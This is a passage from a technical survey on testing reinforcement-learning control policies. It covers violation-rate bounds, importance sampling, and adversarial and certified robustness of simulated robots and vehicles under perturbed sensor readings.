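Choosing among policies creates the same problem. If a developer trains 50 policies that each violate the requirement in 1% of episodes and tests each one in 299 episodes, two or three will probably show no violations by luck. The developer should test the chosen policy again from new starting states.

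Testing a repaired policy also requires new starts. Suppose three of 299 episodes end in violations, the developer retrains the policy on those three starts, and all 299 then pass. The rerun shows that the repair fixed the known failures and caused no new violations in the set. It doesn't support a bound of 1%, because the developer has fitted the policy to some of the test cases.

Testing a policy on its past failures can be misleading. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested five versions of a simulated humanoid robot by replaying the starting conditions from which it had fallen during training. For one version, the replay found no falls, although the robot still fell from other starting conditions.

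Kang and colleagues avoided this mistake by setting aside 1,000 random configurations and using them afterwards to check whether retraining had introduced new failures. But a developer who keeps adjusting the policy until it passes these configurations has started to train on them, so they no longer provide an independent check.

### Failure ratios from a guided search

In Kang and colleagues' experiments with the CARLA driving simulator, 15.19% of MDPFuzz's test cases led to a crash, compared with 6.61% of random ones. Both methods tested the same driving agent, so the difference comes from the starting situations. MDPFuzz deliberately returns to situations that have gone badly, and 15.19% is the crash rate in those situations. A tester also cannot assume that guided testing overestimates the crash rate, because two of the other guided methods had lower rates than random testing.

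The random figure is closer to a failure probability, although it leaves out crashes that the reference policy didn't avoid.

A tester can sometimes correct for a biased choice of starts by importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of start x under the operating conditions and Q(x) its probability in the test. Each violation then counts with a weight:

estimate of p = (1/n) × the sum of P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ) over the episodes i that violate the requirement

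For example, suppose it rains on 1% of a car's trips, but a tester runs 1,000 trips and makes half of them rainy. The car crashes on 100 of the 500 rainy trips and on none of the dry ones. The raw crash ratio is 10%. Each rainy crash has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the corrected estimate is 100 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.2%. This is correct for a car that crashes on a fifth of its rainy trips and never on dry ones, since 1% × 1/5 = 0.2%.

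Uesato and colleagues used this method on agents that seldom failed. Their typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than they had used to train it. They trained a network on records of earlier, weaker versions of the agent to predict failures. They then drew starts at random and ran each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. A start with a prediction of 0.01 was therefore ten times as likely to be run as one with 0.0001, and a fall from it counted a tenth as much.

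To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, this method needed 15,000 episodes for the humanoid, compared with 510,000 for random testing. For a simulated racing car, it needed 750 instead of 11,000.

The correction doesn't work when the tests leave out some of the failures. If the tester never runs a dry trip, no weight can make up for the missing dry crashes. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states the general condition that the test distribution must cover the whole region of failures.

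Sampling some conditions too rarely can also lead a tester to underestimate the risk. In the example, a dry trip has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so a single dry crash would double the estimate from 0.2% to 0.4%. Suppose the car crashes on one dry trip in 1,000. The true rate is then about 0.3%, but the tester has a 61% chance of seeing no dry crash in 500 trips and reporting about 0.2%. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method will often underestimate the risk in this way if the predictor wrongly rates some starts as safe. They were able to check their estimates against millions of random episodes, but a tester with a compute-intensive simulator cannot. They suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

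The problem gets worse as starts become more complicated. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions, although a well-designed test distribution can reduce it. A CARLA start in Kang and colleagues' experiments consists of 66 numbers. Correcting MDPFuzz's crash ratio would also require the probability with which it chose each start, which is hard to calculate because the starts come from a chain of mutations that depends on earlier results.

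### When the operating conditions change

Every bound so far applies to the distribution of starts that the tester used or corrected for. Under the same policy, the car with a crash rate of 0.2% would have a rate of 6% in a town where it rains on 30% of trips.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022) tested a mobile robot that must evade an approaching obstacle in a prescribed way. They drew each episode's start uniformly from the permitted range. After 50 episodes without a violation, they were 92.3% confident that the robot would behave safely with a probability of at least 95%, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.923. The result holds for starts drawn this way. If the robot meets obstacles at close quarters more often in use, its probability of behaving safely could be lower.

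When only the frequency of the tested conditions changes, the tester can reweight the old episodes. This doesn't work for conditions that never occurred in the test, such as a worn brake or a noisy sensor. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for AI agents depend on assumptions about how results carry over to new conditions, and that the audits do not test those assumptions.

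In tests by GS and colleagues, one policy that steered a simulated robot to a goal failed in 2.87% of episodes without noise, within their 5% limit. With random noise scaled to 5% of the range of each sensor reading, it failed in 38.89%. In most of the additional failures the robot did not reach the goal, but the share of episodes that exceeded the safety-cost limit also rose, from 2.09% to 11.20%. The 10,000 episodes without noise were a sound test of the policy with clean sensors, but even a million would not have revealed its sensitivity to noise, which requires a perturbation test to find.

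### Testing the decisions that matter most

Testing a policy from randomly sampled starting states measures its average compliance, but cannot establish that it never violates a requirement. A tester who has a model of the environment can sometimes do better by working out which of the policy's decisions could lead to danger and checking those. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) call this importance-driven testing in *Test Where Decisions Matter*.

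The method takes three inputs. One is a model of the environment in the form of a Markov decision process. The others are a safety requirement with a minimum probability δ of satisfying it, and a policy that always chooses the same action in the same state. At first, the method treats the policy's decisions as unknown and computes two numbers for each state s:

- the optimistic estimate, which is the probability of staying safe if every unknown decision is the best possible
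- the pessimistic estimate, which is the same probability if every unknown decision is the worst possible

The policy's true probability of staying safe lies between them. If the pessimistic estimate is at least δ, the policy meets the requirement from s whatever it does in the states not yet checked. If the optimistic estimate is below δ, the policy violates it. For the remaining states, the method ranks decisions by how much they matter:

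rank(s) = the optimistic estimate after the best action in s − the optimistic estimate after the worst action in s

It asks the policy for its actions in the highest-ranked states, fixes those actions in the model and recomputes the estimates.

Suppose a robot reaches a junction where the left corridor is harmless and the right one leads to the top of a staircase. At the stairs, stepping forward causes a fall and turning back is safe, so this decision has a rank of 1. The junction has a rank of 0 because the robot could still stay safe after either turn. The tester therefore checks the stairs first. If the policy turns back there, the pessimistic estimate at the junction rises from 0 to 1, and the tester doesn't need to check which way the robot turns. If the policy steps forward, the right corridor leads to a fall, so the tester checks the junction next.

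Pranger and colleagues tried the method on a small grid with slippery tiles around a pool of lava. The method classified all 196 states after checking the policy's decision in 33 of them, finding 145 safe and 51 unsafe. When they checked states in random order, they had to query nearly all of them. They also tested drone controllers on a model with 25,517 states, where the drone had to avoid collisions and stay within bounds with a probability of at least 95%. At the strongest wind disturbance, the controller was unsafe in 775 states from which safe flight was possible. The method can separate these avoidable failures from unavoidable ones because its optimistic estimate before any query is the best that any policy can achieve.

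These proofs are about the model, so they apply to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. Building an accurate model is feasible for a grid but much harder for city traffic. For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. If every tested state in a group passed, they counted the whole group as safe. This reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but they acknowledge that it can miss unsafe behaviour, so the result is no longer a proof.

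They planned to extend the method to policies that act at random and to use learned models for continuous environments. Marzari and colleagues still list inaccurate models and rare events over long episodes among the open problems for verifying policies in general.

### Acceptance thresholds

The choice of episodes, the number of claims and the stopping rule all affect the verdict, so the tester should settle them before seeing any results. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate networks, uses the 3/n rule to set the number of runs and registers the analysis plan in advance.

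A plan also determines how often a good policy fails the test. The table gives the chance of passing under two plans. Under either plan, a policy with a violation probability of 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| True violation probability | No violations in 299 episodes | At most one violation in 473 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |

A policy twice as safe as the limit will probably fail the test under either plan, so developers who expect their policy to be close to the limit need many more episodes. GS and colleagues calculate that showing a failure probability below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 episodes if none fail, but 2,275 if 100 fail.

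The cost limit that defines an unsafe episode matters as much as the limit on how often unsafe episodes may occur. GS and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to keep its average safety cost to 25, then counted an episode as unsafe only if its cost exceeded 100. Under mild attacks on the robot's sensors and motors, the upper bound on its failure probability averaged 3.2%. When they lowered the cost limit to 25 per episode, the bound rose to 79.5%. A developer who could choose the cost limit after testing could make the same recorded episodes pass or fail.

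*Article 9* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems before they go on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's intended purpose. Testing must ensure that the system performs consistently and complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The paragraph on thresholds gives no number or confidence level, and it doesn't specify whether a threshold applies to the observed failure rate or to an upper bound on the true rate. That choice can decide whether a policy passes. Two violations in 299 episodes are an observed rate of 0.67%, which meets a 1% threshold, but the 95% upper confidence bound is 2.1%, which does not.

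## Measuring how much perturbation a policy tolerates

A bound on the violation rate applies only to the conditions in which the tester ran the policy, and a robustness test changes those conditions. Two testers who disturb different things, set different budgets, choose the disturbances differently or compare different quantities can rank the same policies in opposite orders.

### Readings, actions and physics

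*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than 60 simulated tasks, disturbs the agent's observations, its actions and the environment's dynamics. In cart-pole, these could be a position reading that is wrong by 0.3 units, a motor that pushes too weakly and a longer pole. A false reading can affect the cart only by changing the agent's decision. With a longer pole, every reading may be correct, but the pole responds differently to the same push. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing robustness to false observations with robustness to changed dynamics, because some papers use "robust reinforcement learning" to mean only the second.

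A tester can try several kinds of perturbation on the same policy. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests simulated robots by adding random noise to their observations, adding noise to their actions and scaling their body mass.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a newer library and benchmark, adds delays and changes to the scene, such as different lighting or a goal in a new place. It also perturbs the reward signal, which can spoil training. A finished policy doesn't use the reward to choose its actions, so perturbing the reward then changes its score but not its behaviour.

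How much harm a disturbance does depends on the task. Chen and colleagues tested their strongest algorithms on two tasks under several disturbances, separately and together. Changed dynamics did the most harm in both tasks. Delays alone cut a one-legged hopping robot's score by about two-thirds, because a late correction makes it fall. When an arm had to push an object, moving the goal cut the score by about a quarter. With all the disturbances combined, scores fell below half of their nominal level, so testing each disturbance separately may underestimate their joint effect.

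### The size of a perturbation

For false readings, the usual budget is a ball around the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define it as

B(s) = { ŝ : ‖s − ŝ‖∞ ≤ ε }

Here ŝ is the false reading, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any one variable, so every variable may be wrong by up to ε at once. For their simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues normalise the variables first, so ε is not in metres or degrees. Suppose a tester normalises cart-pole by dividing each variable by its typical spread, which is 1 unit for the cart's position and 3 degrees for the pole's angle. An ε of 0.05 then allows errors of up to 0.05 units and 0.15 degrees. A developer needs the limits in these units to tell whether a real sensor is accurate enough to stay within them.

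Other tests limit the changes jointly, using the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The difference from the ℓ∞ norm is large when there are many variables. Zhang and colleagues' humanoid robot has 376 variables, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.075 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 0.075 × √376 ≈ 1.45.

The budget may also cover the whole episode instead of each step, as in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026). With the ℓ2 norm, a position error of 0.3 units at each of 200 steps uses up 0.3 × √200 ≈ 4.2 of that budget. Results for "ε = 0.3" in two papers may therefore involve very different disturbances.

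Changes in dynamics usually have physical units. Chen and colleagues multiply gravity by 0.9 or 1.1 at their mildest level and by 0.6 or 1.4 at their strongest. A tester can also allow any change in the dynamics up to a certain size. In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023), Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues measure how far a change shifts the probabilities of the next states from those under the nominal dynamics, and limit that distance to ε. They argue that popular methods, which vary chosen physical parameters or apply one type of force, may not protect against unanticipated disturbances.

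A perturbation's size can be a poor predictor of how much it reduces performance. Chen and colleagues tested a policy that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The strongest blur changed the images by only 13% but reduced the policy to 33% of its nominal performance. Changing the brightness altered the images seven times as much and barely reduced performance. The policy kept 95% of its performance under the strongest change in gravity.

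The effect of an error also depends on how long it lasts. If the error in the cart's measured position is random and changes at every step, much of it cancels out over 50 steps. If the reading is 0.3 units too high throughout, a policy that centres the cart will hold it 0.3 units left of centre. Chen and colleagues therefore record when each perturbation changes, along with its size and random seed, so that others can repeat the test.

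### Random errors, sweeps and attacks

Random errors are the simplest to generate, and they estimate how the policy will do on average if the real errors follow a similar distribution. Gu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the observations and actions of a simulated running robot. The performance of standard algorithms fell quickly as the noise increased, particularly if they had not met noise in training. (Gaussian noise has no maximum, so its standard deviation takes the place of a strict budget.)

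A sweep runs the policy at a series of chosen values, such as gravity at 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 times normal. This works well for one or two physical parameters, but five values for each of four parameters make 5⁴ = 625 combinations. The results also cover only the values tested. Gross and colleagues have a language model, GPT-4, read a simulator's source code and propose the values. For cart-pole, it varies gravity, the cart's mass and the pole's length.

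An attack searches for the most harmful perturbation within the budget. A tester with access to the policy's network can use calculus to find whether slightly raising or lowering each reading would increase a chosen measure of error. The fast gradient sign method changes every reading by ε in the direction that increases the error, in a single step. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time.

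In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) ran both attacks on agents that land a simulated spacecraft, at budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. Averaged over the range of budgets, one agent kept 96.7% of its undisturbed reward under the single-step attack but only 59.0% under the multi-step attack. An agent trained with a different algorithm kept less under the single-step attack (79.3%) than under the multi-step attack (84.8%).

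Neither attack is always stronger, so a tester should run several and report the worst result for each policy. Even that result is only a lower limit on the true loss, because a better attack might do more damage.

### The maximum-action-difference attack

Zhang and colleagues introduced an attack that looks only at the policy's actions. At each step, it searches for the false reading within the budget that most changes the probabilities of those actions:

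choose ŝ in B(s) to maximise KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) )

π(·|s) is the list of probabilities that the policy gives its actions in state s. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far two such lists differ. For a finite set of actions it is

KL = the sum over actions a of π(a|s) × ln( π(a|s) / π(a|ŝ) )

The divergence is zero if the two lists of action probabilities are identical, and it grows quickly when a fairly likely action becomes very unlikely. Zhang and colleagues designed the attack for robots with continuous actions, such as the force at a joint. For these robots, the attack maximises the squared difference between the policy's average actions in the true and perturbed states, scaled by how much its actions normally vary. The search needs some random steps because the divergence has a slope of zero at the true state, so a search that started there and only followed the gradient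 would never move.

The attack ignores whether the new action is worse. Suppose a car is approaching a wall, and its policy brakes with probability 70% and accelerates with probability 30%. The attacker can make the wall seem nearer, which raises the probability of braking to 99%, or farther away, which lowers it to 40%. The divergence is 0.78 for the nearer wall and 0.18 for the farther one. The attacker chooses the larger divergence and makes the wall seem nearer, so the car brakes more reliably than before.

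It also ignores everything after the current step. An attacker may reduce the total reward more by causing a series of small errors that gradually unbalance a robot. Zhang and colleagues' robust Sarsa attack accounts for later steps. It first learns to predict the policy's total reward after each action, then picks the reading that leads to the action with the lowest prediction. The table gives the average reward of their ordinary policies over 50 episodes.

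| Robot | ε | No perturbation | Random errors | Maximum action difference | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the maximum-action-difference attack reduced the reward by 3%, about as much as random errors did. Robust Sarsa reduced it by 80% with the same budget. A tester who used only the first attack would have called this policy robust. On the humanoid, the two attacks did similar damage, and the simpler one didn't rely on a reward prediction, which might be inaccurate.

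There is a theoretical reason to measure changes in action. Zhang and colleagues proved that the largest loss of expected reward from any starting state is at most

2 × (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) × R × D

R is the largest reward for a single step, and D is the largest change in the action probabilities that any allowed reading can cause. With two actions, D is the change in the probability of either one. If D is zero, so is the loss, but the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, the factor in front of D is 19,802, while the total discounted reward can never exceed 100. The bound is therefore useful only if no reading changes a probability by more than about half a percentage point. A large D also doesn't imply a large loss, because a large change in action may not reduce the reward.

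### Certified bounds

An attack can establish a lower bound on how far perturbations reduce a policy's reward. A certificate gives an upper bound on the harm by proving that no perturbation within the budget can do more. *CROP* (2021) provides both kinds of certificate mentioned earlier, one for the action in a given state and one for the total reward.

To certify an action, a tester can pass the whole range of possible readings through the network and compute the range of ratings each action could receive. Suppose the rating for pushing right always lies between 42 and 45, and the rating for pushing left between 38 and 41. Then no reading within the budget can make the agent push left. If the ranges overlap, the tester cannot certify the action, although the agent might still choose it for every reading within the budget.

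Zhang and colleagues report the share of actions they could certify in several Atari games when every pixel could change by 1/255 of its range. In Pong, an ordinary network won by the maximum 21 points without an attack and lost by 21 under attack, and none of its actions could be certified. A network trained to resist attacks still won by 21 under attack, but the method couldn't certify any of its actions either, so a missing certificate is not evidence that a policy is fragile.

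*CROP* notes that total reward is harder to certify because the environment is dynamic. One changed action can lead to states the policy would not otherwise have visited, and the proof has to cover those too.

A common solution is to add Gaussian noise to every reading on purpose and run the policy many times. The added noise blurs the difference between true and false readings, which limits how much an attacker can change the results. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, give the bound

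P(reward ≥ C under attack) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ )

p is the probability of a reward of at least C without an attack, or in practice a lower confidence limit for it. σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, τ is the ℓ2 budget for the whole episode and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

For example, suppose a cart-pole policy is guaranteed to earn at least 150 with probability at least 0.9 when σ is 0.2. Because rewards in cart-pole are never negative, the average reward is at least 0.9 × 150 = 135.

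| Budget τ for the whole episode | Guaranteed probability of at least 150 | Floor for the average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 135 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 92 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 6 |

The full bound in Wang and colleagues' paper combines many values of C and gives a higher floor, but they report that this floor also falls rapidly towards zero as the budget grows. The budgets are also small. A total of 0.2 spread evenly over 200 steps allows an error of only 0.014 per step. The guarantee applies to the policy with noise added to its readings, and this noisy policy usually earns considerably less than the original. Wang and colleagues' training method gave up to twice the certified reward of earlier methods.

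A floor for the average reward also doesn't rule out rare disasters. Li and colleagues certify a measure that penalises variation between episodes as well as a low average. They found that training a policy to avoid risk generally raised its certified floor, especially at larger budgets, but too much caution lowered it again.

### A cart-pole sweep

The following invented example compares two policies. "Wide" balances the pole well but uses most of the track. "Tight" keeps the cart near the centre but is more likely to drop the pole. For each value of ε, the tester runs 100 episodes, adding a new random error of up to ε units to the position reading at every step.

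| ε | Wide: average reward | Wide: worst displacement | Tight: average reward | Tight: worst displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.6 | 190 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 1.9 | 170 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 198 | 2.3 | 130 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 180 | Over 2.4 | 80 | 0.9 |

Plotting either quantity against ε gives a degradation curve. Wide is more robust on the reward curve, losing 20 points by ε = 0.3 while Tight loses 110. But Tight is more robust on the displacement curve, where its worst displacement rises by 0.5 units while Wide's rises by more than 0.8, which takes the cart off the track.

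A breaking point is the value of ε at which the curve crosses a limit that the tester chooses. With the 2.4-unit limit, Wide breaks between 0.2 and 0.3, and Tight doesn't break in this sweep. If the limit is an average reward of 150, Tight breaks between 0.1 and 0.2, and Wide doesn't break. The 2.4-unit limit comes from the safety requirement, so the breaking point for that limit estimates the policy's tolerance.

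The estimate's reliability depends on the number of episodes. At ε = 0.2, Wide stayed on the track in all 100 episodes, but by the 3/n rule, its true probability of leaving the track could still be about 3%.

Mohan and colleagues reduce each reward curve to one number by dividing the area under it by the area for an undisturbed policy. Wide scores 0.98 and Tight scores 0.76. This makes it easy to compare many policies, but the number does not show the breaking point, since a policy whose reward declines steadily can score the same as one that does well and then collapses.

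It can also exceed 1. One of Mohan and colleagues' landing agents scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack. They attribute this to a weak policy that small errors sometimes happened to improve. Another agent, for highway driving, scored exactly 1.000 under every attack, even when combined with filters that severely damaged other agents' readings. Mohan and colleagues don't explain this result. The agent may do much the same thing whatever it observes, like the drifting policy that ignores the cart's position.

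A small drop in reward doesn't show that a policy is robust if the policy earned almost no reward to begin with. Zhang and colleagues trained one Walker2d policy with attacks on half of its training steps. Its average reward was −11.0 without an attack and −11.6 under the worst attack, a drop of only 0.6. The ordinary policy's reward dropped by 3,706 but was still 914 under attack. A report should therefore give the results with and without the disturbance, as well as the difference between them.

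In published benchmarks, too, the ranking of policies depends on which quantity is measured. In Chen and colleagues' tests of a robot arm that opens a drawer, two policies both succeeded about 99.6% of the time under conditions outside their training range. One kept its safety cost, a penalty for pushing the arm's joints to their limits, within the budget in 84% of episodes, while the other never did. Similarly, an attack designed to reduce reward can miss a rise in safety cost, as *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* points out.

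The size of the perturbation also affects comparisons between training methods. Across 220 perturbation configurations, Chen and colleagues found that methods designed for robustness scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones at the mildest level, on a scale where fixed reference results define 0 and 100. At the strongest level, both groups scored much lower, and the lead shrank to 5.1 points.

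### When behaviour should change

Measuring the change in a policy's actions assumes that the actions should have stayed the same. This is reasonable for sensor noise. If the cart is at 0.5 units and the reading is 0.6, the best push is still the one for a cart at 0.5.

The assumption is wrong when the world has changed. Gross and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that has to land under stronger gravity and should use more thrust. A policy that fires its engine as before would have an action difference of zero and would probably crash. They suggest testing whether the thrust increases, so a policy that doesn't change its behaviour would fail. Similarly, if a tester moves the goal, an arm that still reaches for the old place has not adapted.

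Changing the wording of an instruction may or may not change what the policy should do. *RoboPRO* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms in simulated homes, varies the language of its instructions along five axes. The arm should do the same thing if a variation only rephrases "put the cup on the shelf", but should act differently if the variation changes which cup the speaker means.

When the dynamics change, reward is a better measure than action, but part of the lost reward may be unavoidable. Suppose a cart-pole policy earns 200 under normal gravity and 120 under stronger gravity, and a policy trained for the stronger gravity earns 150. At least 30 of the 80 lost points were avoidable, but the other 50 may have been lost because the task is harder.

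Requiring unchanged actions can be too strict even for sensor noise. The agent cannot tell whether a reading rose from 0.5 to 0.8 because of an error or because the cart moved. Suppose a tester requires that no position error of up to 0.3 units changes the push, wherever the cart is. With the other readings held fixed, any two positions less than 0.3 units apart must then get the same push. Steps of that size can cover the whole track, so the push must be the same at every position. Only a policy that ignores the cart's position, as the drifting policy does, can meet this requirement.

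The nominal actions may not be the best reference either. Zhang and colleagues describe a three-state problem in which the policy that is best without an attacker earns no reward once an attacker can swap its readings, while a policy that acts at random still earns some. A policy designed to withstand false readings may therefore need to depart from the nominal actions even when its readings are true.

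### Can the false readings occur?

Zolfagharian and colleagues object that attacks produce unrealistic states, and they are sometimes right. An attacker who changes each variable separately can make the cart's position reading 0.3 units too high at one step and 0.3 too low at the next. If the steps are 0.02 seconds apart, the cart appears to move at 30 units per second, even though its velocity reading may be close to zero. No ordinary cart moves like that, and a simple consistency check would catch the error.

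In an attack on observations, only the readings are impossible. The simulated cart still obeys the laws of physics, and a crash is a real consequence of the agent's actions. The important question is whether something could produce those readings. Zhang and colleagues point to unavoidable sensor errors, such as a GPS error that leads a car into a wall. Gross and colleagues mention both a defective sensor and an attacker who tampers with the data.

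These sources of error call for different tests. An intruder who controls the sensor's wiring can send any numbers, including inconsistent ones, so a worst-case attack is appropriate. A worn sensor's errors aren't chosen to do harm, so random noise or a constant error is usually a better model. The choice matters a lot in the Walker2d results, where random errors caused a loss of 3% and the strongest attack caused a loss of 80%. A developer who expects only wear but tests against the worst case could spend a lot of effort defending against readings that will practically never occur.

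The tester can also make the perturbation set more realistic. Zhang and colleagues allow B(s) to be any set of states that suits the task, so a tester could leave out contradictory combinations. Chen and colleagues measured the size of each disturbance on a real robot and marked it on their degradation curves. A policy whose performance collapses only well beyond that mark may still be fit for use, at least if nobody is attacking it.

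### The two test designs compared

The table compares a test against a safety requirement under nominal conditions with a robustness test.

| | Requirement test | Robustness test |
|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | The stated requirement | The policy's own nominal result |
| Source of inputs | Starting states that can occur in use, drawn at random or found by a search | Comparable starting states, plus random, swept or adversarial perturbations within a budget |
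| Verdict or measurement | Pass or violation in each episode | Change in action, reward or safety cost |
| Aggregation | One valid violation disproves "never"; random episodes give an upper bound on the violation rate | Average or worst loss at each ε, a degradation curve or a certified floor |
| Stopping rule | The first violation, if one is enough, or a number of episodes fixed in advance | All planned values of ε are complete, or the attack has used its planned computation |
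| What a bad result suggests fixing | The decisions that led to the violation, the reward used in training or the requirement itself | The policy's sensitivity to the disturbance, the sensor or motor behind it, or the range of conditions in training |

Even if the damage from an attack has stopped growing after ten steps of the search, a longer search may find something worse. Zhang and colleagues checked their most robust Atari agents by increasing the search from 10 steps to 50, and the rewards did not fall further. This makes a stronger attack of the same type less likely, but it doesn't rule out a stronger attack of another type.

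Repairs also need testing under both nominal and disturbed conditions. Mohan and colleagues found that averaging the last three readings raised one landing agent's score under the multi-step attack from 0.590 to 0.752. However, a filter meant to detect attacks lowered another agent's score from 0.793 to −2.018, doing far more harm than the attack itself. Retraining can work better. When Zhang and colleagues penalised large changes in action during training, the Walker2d policy's nominal reward rose slightly, from 4,620 to 4,912, and its reward under the worst attack rose from 914 to 2,468, which was still only about half of its nominal reward.

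## Testing whether a requirement still holds under perturbation

A robustness test that tracks only reward can miss a safety problem, because a disturbed policy may break its safety requirement and still earn more reward than before. A tester can avoid this by disturbing the policy and checking each episode against the requirement. The results show how well the policy keeps meeting the requirement when disturbed.

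### Attacks that raise the reward

In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) attacked simulated robots that had learned to earn reward while keeping their safety cost under a limit. In the "Run" tasks, a robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. In the "Circle" tasks, it earns reward for following a circle but must stay inside a region smaller than that circle.

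They designed two attacks, both of which replace the true state s with a false reading ŝ in the ball B(s) of radius ε:

- The cost attack chooses ŝ to maximise the average of Q_c(s, a) over the actions a that the policy may take when it sees ŝ.
- The reward attack does the same with Q_r(s, a).

Q_c(s, a) is the expected total safety cost after action a in state s, and Q_r(s, a) is the expected total reward. The policy acts on the false reading, but the consequences depend on the true state.

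An attacker can make a robot break its cost limit by giving it false readings that increase its reward. This works because the tempting policies described earlier, which get a higher reward than the best permitted policy, all break the limit. If false readings raise the best permitted policy's reward above its normal level, its behaviour must therefore break the limit too. Its expected cost is also already equal to the limit, so any increase would exceed it.

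Suppose a car earns more reward the faster it drives, and the speed limit is 3 metres per second. A well-trained policy drives at 2.99. If an attacker makes the speed reading 0.1 too low, the car accelerates to 3.09 and stays over the limit for the rest of the episode, and its reward goes up slightly. Before the attack, the smallest STL margin in the episode is 0.01, which shows how close the car is to the limit. The safety cost is zero and doesn't show this.

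The table shows some of Liu and colleagues' results, averaged over five training runs with 50 test episodes each. The "standard" policies were not trained against false readings. The "smoothed" policy was trained with a method developed for ordinary robustness, which penalises changes in action under the maximum-action-difference attack.

| Task and policy | ε | Reward and cost without attack | Reward and cost under the cost attack | Reward and cost under the reward attack |
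|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run, standard | 0.05 | 561 and 0.16 | 625 and 184 | 625 and 184 |
| Ant-Run, smoothed | 0.025 | 700 and 0.66 | 683 and 70.5 | 724 and 123 |
| Car-Circle, standard | 0.05 | 447 and 1.32 | 248 and 38.6 | 296 and 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle, standard | 0.025 | 707 and 4.55 | 153 and 24.1 | 122 and 20.0 |

In Car-Run, both attacks raised the reward by 11% and multiplied the safety cost by more than a thousand. A tester who looked only at the reward would have concluded that the false readings helped the car. In Ant-Run, where the policy controls a four-legged robot, the smoothed policy kept 98% of its reward under the cost attack. It would pass most robustness tests, yet its safety cost rose from 0.66 to 70.5.

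A guaranteed minimum reward would not have helped either. Wang et al. and Li et al. certify such minimums, but a minimum of 561 for the car would have held throughout an attack that raised the car's cost to 184.

In the Circle tasks, by contrast, the reward fell sharply along with safety, so a reward-based test would have detected the problem. In Drone-Circle, the attack that was meant to raise the reward cut it by 83%, perhaps because it relies on learned estimates of future reward and chooses one reading at a time. Reward is an unreliable sign of danger because it doesn't always fall when safety does.

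The maximum-action-difference attack was good at reducing reward but poor at causing violations. In Car-Circle it raised the cost less than random errors did. Liu and colleagues suggest that a robot whose performance has collapsed may no longer get near the dangerous region. They improved the attack by using it only in states where the expected cost was already high, but even this version raised the cost in Car-Run to only 3.7.

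They also proved an upper limit on the damage. If the attacker falsifies a single reading, the expected cost rises by at most

2 × L × ε × C × ( p + γ/(1 − γ) )

L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with its reading, C is the largest cost of one step, and p is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state next. Liu and colleagues read the term p as a reason to keep a distance from danger. With γ = 0.99, however, p adds at most 1 to a term of 99, so a policy lowers the bound mainly by reacting smoothly and hardly at all by keeping its distance. The bound is also loose. With C = 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if L × ε is below about 0.5.

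The corresponding bound for a whole episode starts from the cost limit and applies only if the undisturbed policy stays within that limit, so it gives no guarantee for the drifting cart-pole policy.

### Training against the attacks

Liu and colleagues next trained new policies while attacking them, increasing ε gradually so that the robots could still learn the task. The table compares the new policies with the standard ones. It shows rewards without an attack, and average costs under the cost attack or the reward attack, whichever average is higher.

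| Task | Reward: standard | Reward: trained on cost attack | Reward: trained on reward attack | Cost: standard | Cost: trained on cost attack | Cost: trained on reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 506 | 498 | 184 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
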